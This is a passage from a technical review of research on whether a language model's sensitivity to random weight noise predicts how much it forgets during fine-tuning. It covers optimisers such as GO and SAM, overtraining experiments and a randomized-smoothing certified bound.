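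Two more models use continuous dropout, at strengths of 0.1 and 0.4. Ordinary dropout switches off a random share of the signals inside the network at each training step, so the model can't depend too heavily on any one of them. The continuous version multiplies the signals by random factors instead of switching some off.

The sixth model uses GO, the Gaussian-augmented optimiser, which Chen and colleagues propose as a way to widen the basin. Each training step works as follows:

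1. For every example in the batch, draw new Gaussian noise, here with σ = 0.01.
2. Add the noise to the weights and compute the example's gradient in the noisy model.
3. Average these gradients over the batch.
4. Remove the noise and use the averaged gradient to update the original weights.

GO therefore lowers the average loss of the noisy copies instead of the loss of the model itself. For small σ, that average is approximately

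L(θ) + ½σ² tr(H),

where L is the training loss and tr(H), the trace of the Hessian, is the mean curvature multiplied by the number of weights. The second term is a penalty on curvature. Suppose training could end in either of two valleys. One has a loss of 1.000 and a trace of 200, and the other has a loss of 1.005 and a trace of 2. AdamW prefers the first because its loss is lower. With σ = 0.01, the penalty is 0.01 in the first valley and 0.0001 in the second, so GO prefers the second, 1.0051 against 1.0100.

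GO and SAM perturb the weights very differently. In a model with d = 127 million weights, √d is about 11,270, and GO's noise has a length of about 0.01√d, or 113. SAM moves the weights by only 0.1 or 1.0, but in the direction that increases the loss fastest. A random direction is almost perpendicular to that one.

### A longer run followed by Alpaca

In a separate comparison, Chen and colleagues train one model with AdamW and one with GO for 300,000 steps, then fine-tune both on Alpaca.

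| Training method | NLL before Alpaca | NLL after Alpaca | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdamW | 2.94 | 3.49 | 0.55 |
| GO | 2.97 | 3.37 | 0.40 |

The GO model starts slightly worse than the AdamW model but ends better, with 27% less forgetting. Perplexity rises from about 19 to 33 for the AdamW model and from about 19 to 29 for the GO model. This is decent evidence that training under noise can reduce forgetting, but there is only one model per method, so the difference could partly be luck.

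The same result gives a rough test of the equal-distance bound. In the AdamW model trained for 40,000 steps, noise at σ = 0.020 raised the NLL by 0.63. To raise it by 0.55, as Alpaca did in the model trained for 260,000 more steps, noise would need a σ of about 0.019, which moves the weights more than 200 units. The longer Alpaca update in the much larger Qwen model moved the weights only 3.14 units. Unless Alpaca moved the small model's weights many times further than that, or the extra training made the model far more sensitive to noise, Alpaca did far more damage than noise of the same length would have done.

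### Distances in the six-model comparison

For the six models trained for 40,000 steps, Chen and colleagues tabulate the NLL at a series of distances, under noise and after fine-tuning on each dataset. The headings give the noise distances in units of 10⁻³√d and the fine-tuning distances in units of 10⁻⁵√d. An entry at 35 therefore means a distance of about 394 for noise but only 3.9 for fine-tuning. These are some of the results at 35 units:

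| Training method | NLL under noise (distance 394) | NLL after fine-tuning (distance 3.9) |
|---|---|---|
| AdamW | 7.41 | 8.07 on code |
| Continuous dropout, 0.1 | 4.97 | 11.72 on code |
| GO | 3.52 | 6.69 on C4 |

The hundredfold difference between the two headings could be a misprint, but the stated fine-tuning distances are plausible. The maximum of 3.9 is close to the longer Alpaca update in Qwen, and it is consistent with how AdamW works. At a learning rate of 10⁻⁵, a typical step moves each weight by at most about 10⁻⁵, which moves the whole model by up to one of the small units. A few dozen steps in a consistent direction would cover the range.

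If the fine-tuning distances were in the larger unit, the longest would be 394. GPT-2's weights have a typical size of about 0.02 at the start of training, so the weight vector of a model this size starts with a length of about 225. Fine-tuning would then have moved the weights further than that initial length, which would be highly unusual for an ordinary run.

### The equal-distance bound fails under either reading of the units

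With the units as labelled, all three models in the extract end up with a higher loss after fine-tuning than under noise 100 times as long. Noise of the same length as the updates would have a σ of 0.00035. For the AdamW model, the quadratic rule puts the damage from such noise at about 0.0001, based on the rise of 0.08 at σ = 0.010. Fine-tuning on code raised the loss by 5.02, about 50,000 times as much. The exact ratio means little, since the rise at σ = 0.010 is rounded and the quadratic rule is an approximation, but no plausible correction would bring the two figures together. (The explanation lies in the curvature along the update.)

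If the headings are misprinted and both sets of distances use the same unit, the violation is much smaller but remains. The entries at 35 then compare noise and fine-tuning at the same distance, and fine-tuning does more damage in every row of the extract. For AdamW the difference is modest, with a loss of 8.07 after fine-tuning and 7.41 after noise. For GO and dropout, the loss is several units higher after fine-tuning than after noise.

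A defender of the bound could object, with some justification, that these aren't normal fine-tuned models. GO's NLL of 6.69 on OpenWebText after fine-tuning on C4 corresponds to a perplexity of about 800. C4 is also web text, so a model that predicts OpenWebText this badly has almost certainly become bad at predicting C4 too. The informal argument is about updates that "enhance" the model, so it doesn't cover an update that makes the model much worse on its own fine-tuning data.

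The dropout result on code is even more extreme, with an NLL of 11.72. GPT-2's vocabulary has 50,257 tokens, so giving each token the same probability would produce an NLL of 10.82. If the small models use that vocabulary, the dropout model does worse than uniform guessing because it assigns high probability to wrong tokens.

The loss on the new data at each distance would show where an update stops being useful. The comparison is a fair test of benign fine-tuning only up to that point, because after it the comparison measures what happens when training goes badly wrong. This objection applies less to the 300,000-step Alpaca result, since a rise of 0.55 is serious forgetting but doesn't ruin the model.

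### The fixed-noise bound depends on where ordinary fine-tuning ends

The difference in distance doesn't matter for the fixed-noise bound, but with σ₀ = 0.035 the bound still fails in all three rows of the extract if the runs at 35 units count as ordinary. Well before the end of the fine-tuning range, the GO model's loss on C4 exceeds the highest loss that any tested noise produced in that model, so the violation doesn't depend on the final, most damaged point.

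For the milder Alpaca runs, whether the damage stays within the limit depends on σ₀. If the limit is taken from the noise results for the shorter-trained AdamW model, the rise of 0.55 is about seven times the limit at σ₀ = 0.010 but just within it at σ₀ = 0.020.

GO makes the choice harder. Its NLL at σ = 0.035 is 3.52. Its starting NLL was probably no lower than AdamW's 3.05, since it started slightly higher in the longer runs. If so, this noise raised GO's loss by at most 0.47, compared with 4.36 for AdamW. GO would then have cut the damage from noise by about 90%, but it cut the damage from Alpaca by only 27% in the longer runs.

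The percentages are rough because this comparison mixes models trained for different lengths of time. GO trains the model on something very close to the noise test, and it improves the test result much more than it reduces the forgetting that the test is supposed to predict. At σ₀ = 0.035, the limit for AdamW is about eight times the forgetting from Alpaca, while for GO the two are nearly equal (0.47 and 0.40). A developer who switches to GO without changing σ₀ therefore loses most of the safety margin.

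### Two models can change places

Chen and colleagues see "consistency across all five metrics" in these results, meaning noise and the four fine-tuning datasets. Their claim has some support, since GO has the lowest loss at long distances both under noise and after fine-tuning. If sensitivity to noise were unrelated to forgetting, the model that tolerates noise best would also forget least on a given dataset only about one time in six. GO's objective nearly guarantees that it tolerates noise, but it doesn't guarantee low loss after fine-tuning, because GO never trained on the fine-tuning updates.

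That result supports GO as a training method more than it supports noise as a test. A developer who wants to rank models must be able to compare those trained without GO, and the noise test ranks these less reliably.

Continuous dropout at 0.1 does much better than AdamW under noise, with an NLL of 4.97 against 7.41 at 35 units, but much worse after fine-tuning on code, with 11.72 against 8.07. No plausible difference in starting loss would explain gaps of 2.4 and 3.7. Someone who used the noise test to choose between these two models would have picked the one that forgets more on code.

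On C4, GO leads only at longer distances. SAM with ρ = 1.0 does better up to 20 units (a distance of about 2.3), even though GO tolerates noise better. This may be because SAM trains with uphill steps of length 1.0 (about nine units), which is within the range of the fine-tuning updates, while GO trains with noise that is far longer and mostly points in other directions. SAM's advantage is also in the part of the range where the models are more likely to be usable.

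These two cases refute the strict form of the ranking claim. To test the claim as a tendency, one can rank all six models from 1 to 6 by how much their loss rises under noise, rank them again by how much it rises after fine-tuning on code, and compare the two orders. At 35 units, the squared differences between the ranks add up to 18. Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 for identical orders and −1 for opposite ones, is then

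1 − (6 × 18) / (6 × 35) ≈ 0.49.

Models that tolerate noise better tend to forget less on code, but the evidence is weak. Six models can be ranked in 720 orders, and 128 of these give a correlation at least this high, so a random order would do so 18% of the time. The correlation would have to be about 0.83 for that chance to fall below 5%. The models are also less varied than their number implies, because SAM and dropout each account for two of them.

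The low correlation of 0.49 across six models doesn't rule out the tendency, because a sample this small could easily produce that value even if the true correlation were quite strong. The experiment shows that exceptions exist, but it has too few models to estimate well how common they are.

### A row that may be a copying error

The results for AdamW after Alpaca look odd because they almost match the results for AdamW under noise, distance by distance, even though the fine-tuning distances are 100 times shorter. That would be a remarkable coincidence, especially as fine-tuning the same model on code takes its loss to 8.07.

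Someone may have copied the noise results into the Alpaca row and changed only part of it. The paper has at least one other slip in its presentation. The discussion attributes an NLL of 5.01 to SAM with ρ = 0.1, while the table gives that value for ρ = 1.0. Neither oddity proves that the Alpaca row is wrong, but it would be unwise to base a conclusion on that row.

The row matters because AdamW is the baseline. If it is wrong, the table can't show how much any of the other methods reduces forgetting on Alpaca at a given distance. A copied row would also make noise falsely appear to track fine-tuning closely, since it would match the original almost perfectly. The comparison of AdamW and GO after 300,000 steps and the results on code and C4 don't depend on this row.

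### Seeds, learning and the size of the weights

The comparison doesn't repeat any training run with a different seed, which sets random choices such as the initial weights and the order of the examples. Two runs that differ only in their seeds produce somewhat different models, so without repeats there is no way to tell how much of a gap comes from the method. The reversal between dropout and AdamW is large enough that chance seems unlikely to explain it. Chance could more easily explain SAM's lead over GO on C4 and the difference between rises of 0.55 and 0.40 after Alpaca. Training three or four models per method would have settled much of this, but would have taken several times the pretraining compute.

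Models compared at equal distance may also have learned different amounts, which could favour GO. Training under noise makes a model's predictions less responsive to changes in its weights, so a GO model may have to move further than an AdamW model to learn the same new task. Suppose GO halves the curvature along the update but doubles the distance needed. The damage would be half as large at any fixed distance, but twice as large once the model had learned the task, because the squared distance would be four times as large.

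Comparing the models at equal loss on the new data would rule this out. *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting* reports such comparisons, and SAM still beats AdamW in them, including in a model with about a billion weights. The benefit of flatter training may therefore be real, but it is unknown whether GO would keep its advantage in the same kind of comparison.

The scale of the weights is another difficulty. Many layers in a GPT-2-style network normalise their input, which largely cancels any change in the input's overall size. Some weights can therefore grow with little effect on the model's predictions. An update of fixed length and noise of fixed σ are then both smaller relative to those weights. GO rewards this growth because it lowers the loss of the model's noisy copies.

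Larger weights could make a model look both less sensitive to noise and less prone to forgetting, without changing what happens when a user fine-tunes it to a given level of performance. This would strengthen the apparent link between the two measures. Scaling the noise and the updates to the norm of each layer's weights would remove much of this effect.

Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the small number of weights in their models is a limitation. A model with 127 million weights is about 55 times smaller than Qwen2.5-7B and far smaller than the models most people fine-tune. The distances can be roughly compared by dividing them by √d, where d is the number of weights. On the small models' fine-tuning axis, the two Alpaca updates in Qwen are then about 0.3 and 3.8 units, so a typical weight in Qwen moved at most about a tenth as far as it would at 35 units. The most dramatic failures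 in the small models occur well beyond either Qwen distance.

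## Whether noise sensitivity predicts forgetting across pretrained checkpoints

Six small GPT-2 models are too few to show how reliably a noise test ranks models by how much they will forget. Two larger sets of experiments offer better evidence. In the first, Springer and colleagues pretrained models with 15, 30 and 90 million weights on between 4 billion and 128 billion tokens of C4. The weight counts exclude the embeddings, which turn each token into a list of numbers. Each run ends in a checkpoint, a saved set of weights that researchers can test with noise or fine-tune.

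### Longer pretraining increases both kinds of damage

Springer and colleagues' main results are for the models with 30 million weights. They found that, at any fixed noise strength, C4 perplexity rose more in the models that had trained on more tokens, and they call this progressive sensitivity.

Measuring damage in perplexity rather than NLL can't have created this pattern. Longer training lowers a model's starting perplexity, so the same rise in NLL produces a smaller rise in perplexity. For example, a rise of 0.1 in NLL raises a perplexity of 30 by 3.2 but a perplexity of 20 by only 2.1. For the rise in perplexity to keep growing with longer training, the rise in NLL must grow even faster.

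As pretraining continued, the perplexity of the noisy models first fell, because extra training improved the models faster than it made them sensitive to noise, and then rose. With stronger noise, it began to rise after fewer tokens. Springer and colleagues call this rise catastrophic overtraining, meaning that more pretraining leaves a model worse once someone has modified it.

They then fine-tuned the models on ten datasets, including school maths problems, Python code and film reviews. At a fixed learning rate, C4 perplexity again rose more in models that had pretrained for longer. The distance the weights moved was roughly proportional to the learning rate and hardly depended on how long the model had pretrained. The longer-trained models therefore forgot more because moving their weights about the same distance did more damage.

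Within this series, the ranking claim holds well. Models trained for longer were both more sensitive to noise and more prone to forgetting.

In practice, though, users usually choose a learning rate that works well on their own data. A more sensitive model may learn the new task at a lower rate, which makes the weight update smaller. When Springer and colleagues tuned the rate in this way, longer pretraining eventually worsened C4 perplexity after fine-tuning on four of the six datasets they plot. A noise test can't predict which datasets will show this effect because it doesn't measure the learning rate a new task will need.

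### The effect in models with billions of weights

Springer and colleagues looked for the same effect in OLMo-1B, an open model whose developers published checkpoints from throughout its pretraining. They fine-tuned several of these on Anthropic-HH, a dataset of instructions and responses. The checkpoint trained on 3 trillion tokens was better than the one trained on 2.3 trillion before fine-tuning, but afterwards it was up to 3% worse at following instructions and about 2% worse on ARC, a set of science questions. Its results fell to about the level of a checkpoint with half as much pretraining.

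This shows that overtraining can matter in a model people use, but it's weaker evidence about noise, because the noise experiments used the small models. The comparison is also confounded, as Springer and colleagues acknowledge, because all the OLMo-1B checkpoints come from a single run in which the learning rate fell over time. Later checkpoints therefore differ in learning rate as well as in the number of training tokens. The small models avoid this problem because each had its own complete run, with a learning rate that ended at zero.

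The 7B models showed no such effect up to 3 trillion tokens, but they may just not have trained for long enough. Three trillion tokens is about 3,000 per weight for a 1B model but only about 430 per weight for a 7B model. The damage in OLMo-1B appeared beyond 2.5 trillion tokens. If the ratio of tokens to weights determines when the damage starts, it would start at about 17.5 trillion tokens in a 7B model. That is an extrapolation from one model, but that much data is realistic, since Meta trained Llama-3-8B on 15 trillion tokens.

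### A network simple enough to solve

Springer and colleagues also prove that both kinds of damage grow in a two-layer linear network, which is simple enough to show why they rise together. The network multiplies its input by two k × k matrices, and pretraining trains it to match a fixed target matrix. In suitable coordinates, the target is a list of strengths, a₁ > a₂ > … > aₖ, which they call features. Starting from tiny weights, the network learns these features one at a time, strongest first. The loss is the sum of the squares of the strengths it hasn't learned yet, so learning feature n lowers it by aₙ².

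The network stores a feature of strength a as a product, √a × √a, with one factor in each matrix. If noise changes one factor, the other factor multiplies the change. A feature that the network hasn't learned has two factors near zero, so it barely amplifies the noise at all. Averaged over many draws of noise with strength σ, each learned feature adds 2kσ²a to the loss. Learning feature n therefore changes the average loss of the noisy network as follows:

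noisy loss after n features − noisy loss after n − 1 features ≥ (2kσ² − aₙ)aₙ.

The two sides are equal when the unlearned features are exactly zero. Suppose k = 100 and σ = 0.1, so 2kσ² = 2, and the target has features of strength 10, 5 and 1.

| Strength of the newly learned feature | Change in loss without noise | Added damage from noise | Change in loss with noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | −100 | +20 | −80 |
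| 5 | −25 | +10 | −15 |
| 1 | −1 | +2 | +1 |

Learning each feature increases the damage from noise. The first two features still improve the noisy network, because they lower the clean loss by more than they add to that damage. The third is weaker than the threshold of 2, so learning it improves the clean network but makes the noisy one worse. Stronger noise raises the threshold, so the noisy network starts getting worse earlier, as in the experiments.

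For fine-tuning, they assume that the new task uses the same features with different strengths. Fine-tuning moves each learned feature from its old strength aₙ to its new strength bₙ, which adds about (bₙ − aₙ)² to the old loss. Features that the network never learned stay at zero, so there is nothing to forget. The damage from fine-tuning therefore also grows as pretraining adds features.

The two kinds of damage rise together because both depend on how many features the network has learned, but their sizes are much less closely related. The damage from noise depends only on the old strengths, while the damage from fine-tuning depends on how far the new task changes them. If the new task also needs the third feature at strength 1, fine-tuning does no damage there, but if it needs strength 4, fine-tuning adds 9 to the old loss, compared with 2 from the noise. So noise doesn't bound forgetting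 even in this network, where both kinds of damage provably grow.

### Training choices that reduce both

The second set of experiments varies how models train as well as how long. In *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting*, Ishaan Watts and colleagues report more than 80 pretraining runs and 3,500 fine-tuning runs with models of 20, 60 and 150 million weights. Three of the researchers also worked on the overtraining paper, so this is more a follow-up than an independent replication.

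They tried three changes to the standard recipe: training with SAM instead of AdamW, raising the peak learning rate, and shortening the annealing period (the final part of pretraining, when the learning rate falls).

They compared forgetting at the common target loss described earlier. For example, if the best AdamW run reached a loss of 1.20 on code and the best SAM run reached 1.25, the target would be 1.25. They fine-tuned each model at about 40 learning rates and used the run that met the target and raised the old loss least. The result is a best case for both models, because a user without the original data can't tell which run that is.

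In the 60-million-weight models trained on 192 billion tokens, fine-tuning on StarCoder, a collection of program code, raised the old loss by about 0.5 with AdamW and 0.1 with SAM, an 80% reduction in forgetting. SAM's benefit was smallest for Tülu-3, an instruction dataset that Watts and colleagues think is closer to the pretraining data.

SAM models forgot less than AdamW models even when both had reached the same pretraining loss. This suggests that SAM did not help only by slowing down learning, which would have made its models resemble AdamW models stopped earlier. The SAM models were also less sensitive to noise, with the largest gap after the longest training.

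The other two changes, a higher peak learning rate and a shorter annealing period, also reduced both noise sensitivity and forgetting. On StarCoder, higher peak learning rates kept helping up to 0.003, the highest tested and ten times the rate that gave the best pretrained model. The best annealing period was the shortest, 5% of training, although 20% gave the lowest pretraining loss. These results are the strongest argument for a noise test, because lower noise sensitivity went with less forgetting, while a developer who looked only at pretraining loss would have picked the recipe that forgets more.

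Watts and colleagues then trained OLMo-2-1B, which had already seen 4 trillion tokens, on another 50 billion with either AdamW or SAM. They fine-tuned both versions to a similar loss on the new data and measured how far the average score on ten benchmarks dropped.

| Fine-tuning data | Reduction in forgetting from SAM |
|---|---|
| MetaMath (maths) | 31% |
| StackMathQA (maths) | 22% |
| Tülu-3 (instructions) | 35% |
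| MusicPile (music) | none |

The MusicPile entry follows the paper's conclusion, but the paper's results section describes the SAM model as more robust on all four datasets, without giving a percentage for MusicPile. If the conclusion is right, the pattern across datasets changed with scale. In the small models, SAM helped least on Tülu-3, and MusicPile was among the datasets where it helped most. Even a noise test that ranks models correctly on average could therefore mislead a developer about a particular dataset.

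They report no noise test at this size. The closest substitute is quantisation, which saves memory by rounding every weight to one of a small number of values. Rounding to 4 bits lowered the AdamW version's score by 4.3 benchmark points and the SAM version's by 2.6, or 40% less. But about four-fifths of the difference between the two rounded models came from a single benchmark, GSM8K, so this is weak evidence that SAM made the billion-weight model robust in general.

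### Moving together is weaker than prediction

In the series of models trained for different lengths, both noise sensitivity and forgetting rose with the number of pretraining tokens. The token count alone, which the developer already knows, would therefore have ranked the models just as well. Among models trained on the same number of tokens, noise sensitivity could be of little use for predicting which will forget more.

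The experiments with SAM and learning rates are more informative because they include models of the same size trained on the same amount of data. But a common cause could still explain their results. SAM, for instance, might flatten the loss in many directions, including the typical random direction and the direction of fine-tuning. Switching to SAM would then reduce both noise sensitivity and forgetting, but that wouldn't show that noise sensitivity can predict which of two SAM models will forget more.

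A proper test would use models that played no part in choosing the noise strength. Researchers would measure the models' noise sensitivity, use it to rank them by predicted forgetting, and then fine-tune them on a new dataset. They would check whether this ranking was more accurate than one based on training length, learning rate and pretraining loss. Neither group reports such a test, but Watts and colleagues may already have most of the data for one, since they measured both noise sensitivity and forgetting in many of their models.

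Later papers that build on these results don't provide the missing test either, but they identify influences on forgetting that a noise test could miss. *Loss Smoothing for Stable Adaptation Under Distribution Shift* (2026) revisits the overtraining experiments and compares three ways to fine-tune: switching abruptly to the instruction data, moving gradually from the pretraining loss to the new loss, and replaying some old data throughout. With the learning rate chosen for performance on the new task, the gradual switch and replay both reduced the damage from overtraining. A checkpoint's noise sensitivity is the same for all three methods, so it can't explain that difference. The ranking claim could still be true, since it compares models fine-tuned in the same way, but the order of the models would have to stay the same from one method to another.

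Pretraining data also affects forgetting. *Early Data Exposure Improves Robustness to Subsequent Fine-Tuning* (2026) mixed some of the data meant for a later training stage into pretraining. Across four training pipelines, further fine-tuning then erased less of what models with 135 million weights had learned in that later stage. A noise test might detect this benefit if early exposure works by making the loss flatter. Otherwise, two models could be equally sensitive to noise and forget very different amounts.

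### Does longer training widen the basin or narrow it?

Chen and colleagues report the opposite trend. They measure the effect of noise at successive points in the pretraining of their small GPT-2 model and find that the basin gradually widens, so they suggest that "over-training" might protect a model against later forgetting, even once its loss has almost stopped improving. They describe the work by Springer and colleagues as concurrent and complementary to their own, but the advice in the two papers conflicts on when to stop pretraining.

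The experiments differ in several ways. The table gives training length as a multiple of the Chinchilla budget, a rule of thumb of about 20 training tokens per weight.

| | GPT-2 model (Chen) | 30-million-weight models (Springer) | 60-million-weight models (Watts) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training length | up to about 8 times | about 7 to 213 times | 10 to 160 times |
| Points compared | snapshots from one run | ends of separate runs | ends of separate runs |
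| Noise | same σ for every weight | scaled to each layer's initial weights | scaled to each layer's current weights |
| Effect of longer training with AdamW | less sensitive | more sensitive | more sensitive |

Training length looks like the best explanation, because the GPT-2 run ends roughly where the others begin. Sensitivity could fall early in training and rise later, which would make both sets of measurements right. The suggestion about over-training would then be wrong, because it extends the early trend into the range where the other two groups measured the opposite.

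This account seems to conflict with progressive sharpening, the tendency of the loss to become more sharply curved during training. Springer and colleagues point to earlier work showing that this sharpening appears early on. *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining* (2026) also connects it to overtraining and describes overtrained models as sharper and more prone to forget. If curvature rises from the start, it's hard to see why the basin would widen at first.

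Learning rates may be part of the answer. Chen and colleagues used the settings from NanoGPT, a public code repository for training small GPT-2 models, which by default lowers the learning rate over 600,000 steps. If they kept that default, the rate was still within about 1% of its peak when their run ended at 40,000 steps. The other two groups tested models after the rate had fallen, and Watts and colleagues found that longer annealing makes a model more sensitive. The GPT-2 snapshots could therefore have missed the phase of training that causes much of the sensitivity. This would explain why the basin didn't narrow, though not why it widened.

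Watts and colleagues also used a lower peak learning rate for longer runs, from 0.001 at 12 billion tokens to 0.0003 at 192 billion, so some of the added sensitivity may come from the lower rate. Springer and colleagues kept the peak at 0.0003 throughout and still saw sensitivity grow.

How the noise was scaled probably explains less. Under noise of a fixed size, the basin could appear to widen as the weights grow, but Springer and colleagues also used a fixed size across training lengths, and the noise did more damage to the longer-trained models. Watts and colleagues scaled the noise to the current weights and saw the same trend.

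A difference in metric could matter for large models, whose basins Chen and colleagues measure with benchmark scores. Longer training may increase the margin between right and wrong answers, so that a benchmark score withstands more noise even while the average loss on web text becomes more sensitive to it. This explanation is less likely for the small GPT-2 model, because the other noise results for that model use NLL.

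The direction of the trend may also depend on the kind of network. *The Butterfly Effect* (2025) slightly disturbed networks during fine-tuning and checked whether a barrier of high loss separated the resulting models from those trained without the disturbance. Longer pretraining made small vision models more stable by this measure. It didn't consistently do so for BERT, an older language model, and it could make decoder-only models, the type behind modern chatbots, less stable. These results measure barriers between fine-tuned models rather than forgetting, but they make it risky to assume that longer training always widens a language model's basin.

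Chen and colleagues could test the main explanations with models they already have. They also trained a GPT-2 model with AdamW for 300,000 steps, which is about 60 times the Chinchilla budget if the batch size was the same. Adding the same noise to this model and the 40,000-step one would show whether the basin keeps widening. Repeating the test on annealed copies of both would show how much the result depends on the learning rate.

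## The proved bound from randomized smoothing, and how small it is

Experiments on a few datasets can't rule out a worse result on another, so Chen and colleagues also prove a worst-case bound that covers every update up to a given length. The theorem is correct, but in Qwen2.5-7B the bound is useful only for updates much shorter than those in real fine-tuning runs.

### From altered images to altered weights

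The theorem comes from work on image classifiers. An attacker can often change a classifier's answer by altering an image too slightly for anyone to notice. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, showed how to rule this out for sufficiently small changes. Their method adds Gaussian noise to many copies of the image, classifies each copy and returns the most common answer. If one answer wins by a wide margin, no change to the image shorter than a certain length, called the certified radius, can alter the result.

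On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, one of their classifiers was both correct and certified at a radius of 0.5 for 49% of the test images. The noise was far longer than that radius, with a length of about 97, because it had σ = 0.25 in each of the 150,528 numbers that make up an image of 224 by 224 pixels in three colours. Cohen and colleagues suggest that the large random changes "drown out" the small deliberate ones.

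The proof doesn't depend on what the noisy numbers represent. *Certified Robustness to Label-Flipping Attacks via Randomized Smoothing* (2020) applies the method to the labels in a training set. Bansal, Chiang and colleagues (2022) applied it to a network's weights in *Certified Neural Network Watermarks with Randomized Smoothing*. They trained image classifiers to give preset, wrong answers on a few trigger images, so that an owner could recognise a stolen copy. Their certificate bounds how many of these answers a thief can erase by moving the weights a given distance. Chen and colleagues use the same idea for language models' benchmark scores.

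### The bound

The smoothed score p is the average of the benchmark score S, here between 0 and 1, over many draws of noise with strength σ. For any fine-tuning update u,

smoothed score after fine-tuning ≥ Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − |u|/σ).

Here Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z, so Φ(0) = 0.5 and Φ(1.28) = 0.9. Φ⁻¹ turns a share back into a position on the curve, so Φ⁻¹(0.9) = 1.28. An update of length σ subtracts 1 from that position, so if p = 0.9, the smoothed score can't fall below Φ(0.28) = 0.61.

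### Why it holds in every direction

The noisy copies of the original model form a cloud in weight space. Fine-tuning shifts the centre of this cloud by u but doesn't change its shape. The smoothed scores before and after fine-tuning are averages of the same function S over the original and shifted clouds. If the shift is short, the clouds mostly overlap and the averages can't differ much.

To find the exact limit, suppose that every point scores either 0 or 1 and that 90% of the original cloud scores 1. In the worst case, the failures lie where the ratio of the shifted cloud's density to the original cloud's density is highest. This ratio depends only on how far a point lies in the direction of u, so the failures all lie beyond a flat boundary perpendicular to u, 1.28σ from the original centre. Shifting the cloud by σ moves its centre to 0.28σ from the boundary, and 61% of the shifted cloud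 still scores 1. Cohen and colleagues derive this limit from the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a standard result about the best way to tell two probability distributions apart.

Because the noise is isotropic, the result of the calculation depends on u only through its length. The calculation requires no assumptions about the network's design or how smoothly S changes. *Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers* (Salman, Yang and colleagues, 2019) gives a different proof that covers any score between 0 and 1. It shows that Φ⁻¹(p) changes by at most 1 for each σ that the centre of the cloud moves.

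Cohen and colleagues also prove that no larger radius can be guaranteed without knowing more about the classifier than how often it gives each answer under noise. *Formalizing Generalization and Adversarial Robustness of Neural Networks to Weight Perturbations* (Tsai, Hsu and colleagues, 2021) uses the sizes of the weights in each layer to bound how much a small change to every weight can shift the margin between two answers. Its theorems cover simpler networks than the transformers used in language models.

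### What it guarantees for Qwen2.5-7B

In the example that Chen and colleagues give, σ is 0.003 and the smoothed safety score on AdvBench is at least 0.9. With p = 0.9, the bound gives these guarantees:

| Update distance | Distance divided by σ | Guaranteed smoothed score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.33 | 0.83 |
| 0.003 | 1 | 0.61 |
| 0.0038 | 1.28 | 0.50 |
| 0.01 | 3.3 | 0.02 |
| 3.14 (longer Alpaca update) | 1,047 | below 10⁻²³⁷⁰⁰⁰ |

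No score can be negative, so the last row adds nothing to what a developer already knows. The shortest update Chen and colleagues list has a length of 0.071. It comes from fine-tuning on harmful data at a low learning rate, and its guarantee is also practically zero. They put the edge of the guaranteed region at a length of 0.01 and acknowledge that none of the fine-tuned models they measured lies inside it. Even at 0.01, p would have to be about 0.9996 for the guarantee to stay at 0.5.

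At a learning rate of 10⁻⁵, a single AdamW step can move the weights of a seven-billion-weight model by up to about 0.84 units, more than 200 times the distance at which the guarantee falls to 0.5.

Measuring p more precisely would extend the guarantee only slightly. If a developer draws 100,000 noisy samples and every answer is safe, the developer can be 99% confident that p is at least 0.99995, which extends the 0.5 radius to about 0.012. Doubling the radius again would take nearly two quadrillion samples, all of them safe. *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (2025) calls even tens to hundreds of thousands of samples per input impractical for large models that handle both images and text.

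Stronger noise would also extend the radius, if the model could tolerate it. Chen and colleagues mention elsewhere that p stays above 0.9 at σ = 0.03. If that figure is right, the 0.5 radius is 0.038, still only about 1/80 the length of the longer Alpaca update.

### The missing factor of √d

A model can survive noise 251 units long and still have a certified radius of a few thousandths of a unit. This is because the noise has length σ√d, with √d about 84,000 here, while the certified radius is only a small multiple of σ.

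This noise typically moves the model only 0.003 units along any direction fixed in advance. The longer Alpaca update moves it about 1,000 times as far along the update's own direction, so we learn very little from a noise test about what happens that far out.

Suppose a model scores 1 until its weights have moved 0.015 units in one particular direction, and 0 beyond that. Noise with σ = 0.003 moves the weights past this threshold about once in 3.5 million draws, so all 100,000 samples would probably score 1. Yet an update of only 0.02 units in that direction would reduce the score to 0. Good scores under random noise of length 251 therefore don't guarantee that the model will withstand every update of that length.

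Bansal and colleagues searched for the most harmful direction in which to move the weights of an image classifier with ten possible answers. Moving the weights 1.8 units in the direction they found reduced accuracy to 8.4%, about the level of random guessing, so no valid certificate for that network's accuracy could extend that far. The first pass of ordinary fine-tuning on the same kind of images moved the weights between about 3 and 20 units, depending on the learning rate.

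The theorem doesn't show that noise is a "theoretical upper bound" on the damage from benign fine-tuning, though Chen and colleagues also describe noise that way. If noise lowers a score by 0.1, from 1 to 0.9, the theorem still allows an update of length 0.0038 to lower the smoothed score by another 0.4, so neither the equal-distance bound nor the fixed-noise bound follows from it.

### A noisy model and a bounded score

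The theorem bounds the score of the fine-tuned model with noise added to its weights. Most users would run the model without noise, and its score could then be very different. After Bansal and colleagues fine-tuned one of their watermarked classifiers for 50 passes through the data, the median noisy copy still gave the preset answer on every trigger image, but the network without noise did so on only 9.4% of them. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because the update was far outside the certified radius.

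A company that runs the model itself could keep the noise in, but if the developer publishes the weights, users can leave it out. Chen and colleagues suggest adding a single draw of noise, and they find that one draw gives results similar to many. They also cite a theorem that one draw is unlikely to score far below the average. The theorem requires a limit on how fast the score changes as the weights change, and a score that jumps from 1 to 0 has no such limit.

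The theorem also needs a score with a fixed range, which rules out the average NLL. Suppose a model's loss is zero except in a region that noise reaches once in a million draws. An update of length σ towards that region makes noise reach it about 87 times as often. If the loss there is 1,000, the average loss rises from 0.001 to 0.087. If it is a billion, the average rises from 1,000 to 87,000. Nothing limits the loss in that region, so nothing limits the rise in the average. (An appendix by Chen and colleagues states the lemma from Salman and colleagues for any real-valued function, but the original covers only functions between 0 and 1.)

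Bansal and colleagues use a version based on percentiles, which works even when the loss is unbounded. After an update of length σ, the noisy model's median loss can't exceed the 84th percentile of its losses before the update. But the required percentile rises with the length of the update, and for the longer Alpaca update it is too close to 100 to estimate with any feasible number of samples.

### How close to 1 the smoothed score would have to be

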